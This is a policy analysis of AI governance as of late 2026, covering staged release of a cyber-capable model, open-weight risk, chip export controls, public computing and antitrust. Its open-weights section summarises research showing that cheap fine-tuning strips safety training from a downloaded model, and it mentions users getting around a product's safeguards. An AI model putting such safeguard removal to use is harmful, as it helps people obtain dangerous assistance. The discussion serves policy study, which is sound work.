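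Even the higher number is small. Maintainers patched about 90 flaws a month over the seven months, and at that rate the other 4,458 would take about four years. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws, and it began offering projects a scanner so they could check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and assessed 34, of which 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

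VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers are so far known to have exploited two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But one would expect roughly the same result if withholding Mythos had worked, since most attackers never had the model, so the low number doesn't show which explanation is right.

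Flaws are getting harder to keep secret. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, although some may just be double entries. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws if Anthropic held them back, and Anthropic seems to share the worry. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that from 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find them. Maintainers had asked for less pressure, and the shorter deadline adds to it.

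In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Withholding Mythos in April still looks like the right decision, because releasing it would have given attackers the tool on the same day as defenders. But withholding it mostly helped organisations with the staff to act on what the model found.

### Who is protected first

The power-based objection is that one company drew up the list. At least five of the eleven outside launch partners (Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. An innocent explanation is that billions of people use these companies' software. A patch to Windows protects even a village clinic whose staff have never heard of Glasswing. But it doesn't protect the clinic's own booking system, and until October the clinic had little chance of getting Mythos to check that system.

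A place on the list is also worth money. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and for six months they could use a model that a competing start-up probably couldn't buy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes how Anthropic also cleaned up its own systems. That was sensible, because theft of Mythos would have defeated the purpose of withholding it, but few hospitals could have done the same.

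Under the October rules, members must also let Anthropic keep their data as a condition of access so that it can look for misuse, although the company has promised an option without this requirement. A power company outside the US that wants the highest level of access must also go through a review in which the US government takes part.

Someone had to choose among the applicants, and a government-run list would probably have taken longer to set up. Publishing the criteria was an improvement, because a rejected hospital can now see which condition it failed. The hospital would be better protected if someone outside Anthropic could hear an appeal, and if the company published how many applicants it rejected, by size and country.

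### A weakness in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

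In July Anthropic had published two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. The December weaknesses do affect systems in use, and vendors can't patch them because the flaws are in the mathematics of the algorithms. Every organisation that relies on these algorithms has to replace them, and publishing the details now would help attackers until that is done.

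The secrecy also gives the two companies an advantage. They know which algorithms are weak and can replace those first. They have also brought forward their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. A bank in Brazil that uses ten algorithms has to replace all ten or guess which ones are weak. Naming the weak ones would help the bank but also tell attackers where to look.

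The companies mention telling only the American government. Its National Security Agency protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it could benefit if other countries were slow to switch. But the agency publicly called for a faster switch on 2 December, which suggests it does not want a delay. Eight companies backed that call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which does not mention what two of them had found. Setting a fixed date for publishing the names of the algorithms would limit how long anyone could benefit from knowing them early.

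### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The developer can't raise the price, read what users type, change the model's behaviour or cut anyone off.

Anthropic's customers lacked that protection in June, when the company received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and restored Fable about two weeks later, as Fortune (2026) reported. The shutdown would not have affected a business running a downloaded model.

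Users of a downloaded model still depend on a developer for the next version, because the model does not improve unless someone retrains it. Asawa and Gonzalez add that calls for open models are not enough to get them built. Training a frontier model takes data, staff and computing power that few organisations can afford, and the return is so uncertain that they expect private markets to fund too few open ones.

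The features that protect users from the developer also protect criminals from it. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filter and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this training on a large Meta model in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), using one graphics chip and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests. A developer that discovers such a problem after release can take the weights off its website, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

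Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. This did not harm the models' other abilities, and the models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such text. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. This approach seems much less promising for hacking, because a good programming model needs to be able to find mistakes in software.

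### How much danger a release adds

A dangerous model adds no risk if people can already do the same things with other tools. Researchers call the risk a model adds beyond existing tools its marginal risk. In the example of beginners growing a virus, 12 of 40 succeeded with the model and 4 of 40 with the internet alone. If 11 of 40 could succeed with a model that anyone could already download, releasing the new one would add very little risk.

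Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to earlier research in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) later measured the added risk of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before OpenAI released the model's weights, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added at most a little biological capability compared with other open models.

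This was a serious test, although OpenAI was judging its own product. One weakness is that the standard of comparison changes with every release. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, and each of five successive open models raises the rate by 4 percentage points. Each release looks acceptable compared with the one before, but after the fifth, 30% of beginners succeed.

Both studies also came before Mythos. If someone published the weights of an equally capable model while thousands of reported flaws were still unpatched, the added risk could be large until they were fixed. The clinics and volunteer maintainers who were never on Anthropic's list would get the model at the same time as attackers, but attackers can usually exploit a flaw sooner than a small clinic can install a patch.

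Anthropic itself made a marginal-risk argument in June. It said that the flaws someone had used Fable to find, after getting around its safeguards, were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. If that argument justifies leaving Fable on the market, it also justifies allowing an open-weight model that can do no more than those other models.

### Warnings and Chinese competitors

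The best open-weight models are Chinese, and some people suspect that American companies exaggerate the danger of open-weight models to get rid of Chinese competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the largest American developers are raising the alarm while low-priced Chinese models are taking business from them.

The financial motive certainly exists. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a job with two million input tokens and half a million output tokens costs $45. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the chips. If that price were a tenth of Fable 5.1's, the same job would cost $4.50.

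The companies' best answer is that they warn about their own models too, at some cost to themselves. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A week earlier, both companies had signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. More than 100 other companies also signed, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Those two also make money by hosting open-weight models.

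This makes it hard to believe that the warnings are only a pretext. But the companies may still have a commercial motive, because describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mostly marketing, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

The rules these companies ask for are better evidence than their motives. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would stop law-abiding American firms from using them, but not a criminal who already had a copy. It would help Anthropic's sales a lot while doing very little for safety. A rule that applied the same tests to every model would be much easier to defend. It would still favour closed models, because their developers can pass the tests with the help of a filter that users can't remove, but that advantage reflects a real difference in danger, at least while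 the filter works.

### Between secrecy and release

Asawa and Gonzalez believe it is possible to avoid both unsafe AI and consolidated power. They want new nonprofit institutions with enough money and computing power to work at the frontier, train researchers and advise governments. They also want outside scientists to have secure access to the internals of companies' models, under rules the companies did not write. At present, a developer can decide who gets access, what they may study and when their access ends.

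Asawa and Gonzalez are right that policymakers have more than two options and that regulators who learn everything from the companies will regulate badly. But their institutions would spread knowledge about AI more than control of it. A university team with full access to Mythos might discover that it secretly favours its maker's products, and could tell the public, but the clinic would still have no access and Anthropic could still raise its prices. They also suggest that the frontier companies help to pay for the institutions, which would bring back some of the conflict of interest they want to remove. Permanent government funding might avoid that, but would make the institutions dependent on the government they advise.

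Staged release does more to address control. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 and then to anyone who meets published criteria, but it could stop or reverse the expansion at any point. In a stronger version, a developer might keep a model closed for 18 months while others fixed the flaws the model could find, then publish the weights unless an independent evaluator objected. By then the developer would have a better model to sell, and everyone else would have a useful one that nobody could take away. Asawa and Gonzalez draw a similar lesson from patents, which give inventors temporary protection in exchange for publishing how an invention works.

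A delay like this gives people time to patch software against hacking, but it doesn't suit biological weapons. Human bodies will be just as vulnerable to a new virus in 18 months, and vaccines and better detection usually take longer than that. For a model that could substantially help someone start a pandemic, the choice is closer to a real one than Asawa and Gonzalez suggest. Somebody has to keep the weights, and the remaining questions are who keeps them and who can inspect them.

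## Control of chips and computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through its hardware because chips, unlike model weights, can't be copied. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a data centre that uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Officials can count the chips, block particular buyers from getting them, and estimate how much training they allow. Only a few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

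A government that controls chips can find out who can train large models, decide who may have the chips, and use the chips themselves to enforce limits on training.

### Counting chips and switching them off

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster of chips able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its top speed would take 29 days to train such a model, so the government would have known which companies could build one before any of them had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

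Today's state laws, which also use the figure of 10²⁶, rely on each developer to report that its model has passed it. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would help officials check. If the registry showed that a company owned 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, officials would know that it could pass the limit in about two months, but not whether it had. A leak from the registry would also tell rivals a lot about the company's plans. A registry would still be worth having even if AI never injured anyone, because a company's stock of chips is a fairly good sign of how far ahead it could get.

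Enforcing limits through the chips is a more speculative idea. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a manufacturer could restrict how fast they communicate, leaving them fit for small jobs but too slow to train a large model together. Manufacturers could also design chips to stop working unless somebody renewed their digital licences every month. Anyone who controlled the renewals, or stole the keys used to issue them, could switch off an AI company's or another country's data centres.

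Sastry and colleagues also consider multiparty control, in which a large training run can start only after several parties approve it. If a run needed approval from any three of five governments, no single government could start or stop it. Few other technical proposals do as much to divide power. But the governments would have to learn enough about the run to judge it, including details the developer wants to keep secret, and cautious governments could block a lot of useful work.

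Congress may soon adopt a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act. As its sponsors first wrote it in 2025, the bill would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, so that officials could tell if a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to Shenzhen. Lawmakers moved in July to put it and two other export bills aimed at China into the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

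### What American export rules are for

Governments have mostly used their control of chips to decide who gets them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, and its stated reasons have shifted between preventing particular harms and keeping America ahead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of Biden's presidency, would have set rules for chip sales to every country. It would have banned sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, capped them for about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS gave both harm-based and power-based reasons. It feared that advanced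 models would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, and it wanted to preserve American leadership in technology.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". They gave their goal as "global AI dominance" and named no specific harm they hoped to prevent.

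In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on chip exports to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets Nvidia apply to sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, and commits BIS to considering each application on its merits. Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200s as it ships to American customers, so if it had shipped a million to Americans, it could ship China up to 500,000. At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, those 500,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

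A limit of this kind can preserve a lead, but a model that helps someone make a virus is just as dangerous if another country has twice as many chips. To prevent harm, BIS would need to limit the total or check what buyers do. It does some checking by requiring buyers to screen remote users and prohibiting certain military uses of the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence since 2023 for shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one over the internet. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, chip sellers and data centres anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will supply Chinese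 companies with a significant amount of computing power. Data centres that were already supplying such computing power have 90 days to get one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's top speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. About 760 H200s reach the limit, and they would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. BIS also adds together the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting one large training run among twenty sites with 700 chips each.

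| Date | What BIS did | Harms it cited | National advantage it cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Limited chip exports worldwide, along with the weights of some advanced models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, mass surveillance | American technological leadership |
| May 2025 | Withdrew those limits | None in particular | "Global AI dominance" |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider H200 sales to China | Use by unauthorised or military customers | American "technological superiority" |
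| November 2026 | Restricted remote access by Chinese companies | Weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms, disinformation | Worldwide adoption of American technology |

The last entry comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule's text is mainly about harm, but the rule sorts customers by nationality. A Chinese company can rent 1,000 H200s to design medicines only if its supplier has a licence, while a French company could rent the same chips without showing that it tests its models. Sorting customers this way makes sense if the main worry is the Chinese military, but much less sense if the worry is an accident or a model that escapes its developer's control.

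Renting chips to a risky customer is also safer in one respect than selling them. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cloud company can demand audit results before a customer uses its chips, and cut the customer off later. Nobody can cut off access to a chip already in Shenzhen. BIS will consider licences for remote access case by case, so it could make safety tests a condition. The rule would then depend partly on how a customer behaves.

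BIS also added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. The requirement may be a reasonable precaution against smuggling, but the exemption means Amazon can fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

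### Evidence that the controls slow China

Most of the evidence about the November rule so far is forecasts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That has not happened yet, and people close to a Chinese developer may have reason to stress the damage while BIS is taking comments on the rule.

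Suppose each new Moonshot model matches what the best American company had six months earlier. Doubling the time between releases from six months to a year would then increase Moonshot's average lag by only a third, from 9 months to 12. With a release every six months, its newest model is always between 6 and 12 months behind. With a release every year, it is between 6 and 18 months behind. The lag would be longer if the models were also more than six months behind at release.

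Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and expects the new chip rule to push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both the defences and the chip rule. If Chinese models fall nine months behind, the upper end of the range in Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it will be hard to tell how much of the gap the chip rule caused.

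The longer record of export controls is also mixed. The American lead in AI has shrunk to a few months, as Chris Meserole testified, despite years of controls. It might have shrunk faster without them. Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the lead, but his company competes with the Chinese developers they restrict.

Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. An operator that deals only with a middleman may not know the real customer, so BIS now expects data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

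Better methods are harder to police than chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Sastry and colleagues expected this kind of progress to weaken controls on chips, because each year it takes less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

How much this matters depends on the aim of the controls. Suppose today's best American model took ten times as much computing power as any Chinese company can get, and better methods cut the requirement by two thirds each year. A Chinese company could match that model in a little over two years, but American companies would have used the same methods to move further ahead. The controls would have preserved the American lead while only delaying a Chinese model with the abilities that made today's American one dangerous.

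Some dangerous models need few chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, under a thousandth of the state threshold. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on chips can't reliably restrict a small model that designs pathogens, or a single copy of a large model that someone has downloaded.

Delays also hurt people outside China, who would have fewer good open-weight models to download. The chips Chinese companies give up remain available to other customers. Data centres in Asia have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and by late November the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% in under a month, according to an index that The Business Times cites. Prices fall for other reasons too, but cheaper chips would help the American companies that are already ahead.

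Congress may go further than BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add all three export bills to the defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

### A coalition of democracies

In the June essay where he called for a power to block dangerous models, Amodei also proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, help defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

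Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If he is right, and if AI can also make a dictatorship permanent, it matters a great deal which governments get it first. Democracies are unusually well placed to decide this because the US, Taiwan and the Netherlands between them dominate the chip supply chain. They have to act together, since an American ban on selling chips to China achieves little if China can buy the machines to make its own.

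The coalition would also reward governments for limiting their own power. A country that wanted 50,000 advanced chips for its hospitals and universities, for example, would have to give its citizens protections like those Amodei wants for Americans, including limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Few other proposals give governments such a strong reason to accept limits they would rather avoid.

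But the founding members would have much more power over newcomers than newcomers would have over them. The other members could stop a small member's chips if it broke the rules, but to punish the US they would have to act against the country whose companies design the chips. Amodei writes that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. A government that cannot run its hospitals without American hardware would formally have that authority, but would hesitate to use it against American wishes.

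Recent American policy gives allies reason to worry. The 2025 rule exempted 18 allies but capped chip exports to Poland, a democracy and NATO member. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also applied to citizens of allied countries. Remote off switches would make allies more dependent on the United States, because without them, chips already in a data centre in Warsaw would keep working after a quarrel with Washington.

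The coalition would also benefit suppliers, since every member would buy from the same few chip and cloud companies, and Chinese developers would find it harder to compete with companies like Anthropic. It would therefore give a great deal of power to both governments and companies, although Amodei doesn't fully trust either with AI.

Control over chips might also not last. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to a country gives it a stronger reason to build a separate supply chain, which outsiders could not use to monitor or restrain it. They note that some critics would rather have kept China dependent on chips from democracies. A country that still buys American chips risks losing access to them if it refuses inspections. Amodei hopes for an eventual agreement with authoritarian governments on slowing development, and a complete ban on chip sales would remove one of the best incentives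 for them to sign it.

The coalition would concentrate less power if members kept enough chips on their own soil that nobody could switch off remotely, and if nobody could cut off a member before an independent tribunal had heard its case. These safeguards would slow the punishment of a member that did turn to repression. That delay seems acceptable, because the alternative is to trust one government's judgement of every other.

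### Public computing programmes

Governments can also spread AI capability by buying chips for people who cannot afford them. Private companies own most of the computing power used for AI. Sastry and colleagues suggest that this is one reason computer science professors move to industry, leaving fewer people to train students or check companies' claims about their models.

California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium has until January 2027 to report, but the law makes its work conditional on funding from the legislature. The US National AI Research Resource began in 2024 as a pilot that gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on computing donated by companies. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion for the full programme over six years. If all of that were spent on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it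 would pay for about 25,000 running continuously for the six years. The EU has a supercomputer in Germany, Jupiter, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and it plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

The table compares these with two private clusters as they stood in 2025. Every chip is treated as being as fast as an H100, except Amazon's, which are about a third slower. Newer chips would be faster.

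| Cluster | Status | Chips | Time to complete 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | Public, in planning | Undecided | – |
| Jupiter | Public, running | About 24,000 | 4 months |
| US research resource, on the task force's budget | Public, proposed | About 25,000 | 4 months |
| One EU gigafactory | Partly public, planned | About 100,000 | 29 days |
| xAI's site in Memphis | Private, 2025 | About 200,000 | 14 days |
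| Amazon's cluster for Anthropic | Private, 2025 | Nearly 500,000 | 9 days |

One gigafactory would therefore have half as many chips as xAI already had at a single site in 2025, and companies have kept building since. The difference is larger in practice, because a company can use its whole cluster for one model while a public programme has to share its chips among many users. If 500 research teams divided 25,000 chips equally, each would have 50 and would need almost 160 years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

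Public clusters on this scale could help researchers study open-weight models, test safety methods and find mistakes in companies' claims, but they will not give universities a frontier model of their own. A government could also reserve a whole cluster for one public model. Sastry and colleagues point out that giving researchers credits to spend with existing cloud companies is the quickest way to help them, but can strengthen the largest of those companies. A publicly owned cluster avoids some of the dependence on cloud companies, though it will probably still use mostly Nvidia chips.

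A programme designed to spread power can also leave harm unaddressed. A team with 50 chips could complete 10²³ operations in about two months, more than AlphaFold 2 needed. If the team trained a model on viral genomes, the state AI laws would not apply, because the model would be far too small. Biden's order had set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Trump revoked it along with the rest of the order.

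A committee that judges applications only on scientific merit could easily miss the danger. But a public cluster is one of the easier places to catch it, because the operator knows who each user is and can refuse or withdraw access. If 10 of the 500 teams wanted to train models on viruses or toxins, the operator could let the other 490 start right away while a biosecurity expert read those 10 applications. It could also require tests before any of the 10 teams published its model's weights.

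## Antitrust action against AI companies

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, deals with the companies that already supply AI developers with chips, whereas public computing clusters add another source. It restricts agreements between competitors and lets authorities block mergers and stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals. Because authorities can act without an accident or misuse, antitrust fits the power-based approach, and it is that approach's oldest tool.

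### Where market power lies

Market power is a company's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and applications such as ChatGPT. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a cloud company can raise prices or worsen terms for every developer that rents its chips. Search engines, phones and messaging apps also give their owners power, because a developer with a good model still has to reach people.

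| Point in the supply chain | Leading companies | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the smallest chips | ASML | All of it |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 71% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | 80–95% (2023) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20% and 13% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Models sold to businesses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27% and 21% (2025) |
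| Online search in the US | Google | 89% (2020) |

The range for Nvidia comes from *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), and the search figure comes from a federal court. The research firms TrendForce and Synergy Research Group estimated the shares for chipmaking and cloud computing. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated the shares for models. That estimate is probably out of date because Anthropic has grown so fast since then.

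Sitaraman calls cloud computing an oligopoly and the model layer more competitive. That is probably right, even though models score higher on the index of concentration from the GDPR studies, at about 0.28 compared with 0.15 for cloud computing. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated. But Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years, which could hardly have happened if its customers had been locked in. Leaving a cloud company is harder. Sitaraman and Narechania mention fees for moving data out, multi-year contracts, and staff who know only one company's system.

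Ownership also links the layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains the Gemini models and owns the leading search engine. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic.

### What authorities have done

The table lists the main American and European actions that affect AI companies.

| Action | Finding | Remedy | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
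| FTC study of cloud and AI partnerships | The deals could lock developers in (January 2025) | None, since it was only a study | Finished |
| Justice Department against Google, over search | Illegal monopoly (August 2024) | Limits on exclusive deals, and some sharing of data (September 2025) | Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| FTC against Meta, over social networking | No current monopoly (November 2025) | None | The FTC appealed in January 2026 |
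| European Commission against Meta, over WhatsApp | At first sight, a breach of competition law | Free access for rival AI assistants (June 2026) | Investigation continues |
| FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | None yet | None yet | Opened in summer 2026 |

The FTC's study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return, they received shares, a portion of revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights. The developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it with that company, other cloud companies can't compete for that $3 billion. The FTC's staff also warned that the investors could see sensitive technical and business information.

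Some of the exclusivity has weakened without a court case. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and within days OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. But the ties have also multiplied. In November Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

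The Google case began in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and Judge Amit Mehta did not choose the remedies until September 2025. Mehta wrote that AI companies were by then better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades, and he treated this as a reason for restraint. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for prominent placement on phones and in browsers.

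He did extend the remedies to AI products. Google may pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but not to leave out a rival chatbot. AI developers can also qualify for some of Google's search data. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped this demand in March 2025 because it feared unintended effects on a fast-changing industry.

The FTC sued Meta two months after the Google case began and lost almost five years later. The judge found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube, regardless of its position in 2020.

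The European Commission has tried to avoid this kind of delay in its WhatsApp case. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp tool for businesses to exclude companies whose main service was an AI assistant, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. Meta's own assistant remained on WhatsApp. In March 2026 Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

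On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and keep it until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had previously issued only one such interim order under its current rules, in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10% of its yearly revenue.

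Meta said it would appeal. It complained in a statement that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair point, because an order meant to protect newcomers also helps the best-known chatbot in the world. The Commission could have limited free access to small companies, but that would have excluded OpenAI, which may be the rival most able to take users from Meta. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

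The FTC's newest inquiry is about harm, although the agency is an antitrust authority. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) describes an investigation into unfair or deceptive acts and risks to consumers, and says the agency also plans to request information from the evaluator METR. The statute behind the investigation also covers unfair competition, but neither of the news reports that Bot Mutiny summarises mentions a complaint about market power.

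### Rules made in advance

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect lawsuits like these to work less well than rules made in advance. An antitrust case normally starts after competition has been damaged, concerns one company's conduct and takes years. They would rather use the rules that legislatures developed for railways, telephones and electricity, which, like AI, have high fixed costs and tend towards monopoly.

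One of these rules is structural separation, which bars a company from running two connected businesses. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, because a railway that sold coal had a reason to delay other sellers' coal. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from models and applications in a similar way. Google would then have to give up either its cloud or Gemini. If the rule were as strict as the one for railways, Amazon could not rent chips to Anthropic while owning part of the company.

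A milder rule lets a company keep both businesses but makes it serve every customer on equal terms, at published prices. This is harder to enforce. Suppose an hour of chip time costs a cloud company $1.20 to supply, and it charges $2 to everyone, including its own model division. A start-up that needs 10 million hours pays $20 million. The division pays the same for the same number of hours, but $8 million of that is profit that stays inside the company, so the company's actual cost is $12 million and the start-up is at a disadvantage despite the equal prices. A regulator could set the price close to $1.20, as regulators have done for some utilities, but it would have to find out the company's actual costs.

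Narechania and Sitaraman would also consider equal-access rules for models, which could conflict with safety. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to two large security firms and withheld it from their smaller competitors, which equal-access rules usually forbid. A workable rule would let a developer refuse customers on safety grounds, as long as the developer publishes its criteria and applies them to its own investors and partners.

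Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave. People became more willing to switch telephone companies once they could keep their numbers. In AI, a common interface could let a business switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting its software. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. No company would then be the only one to benefit from what its users type.

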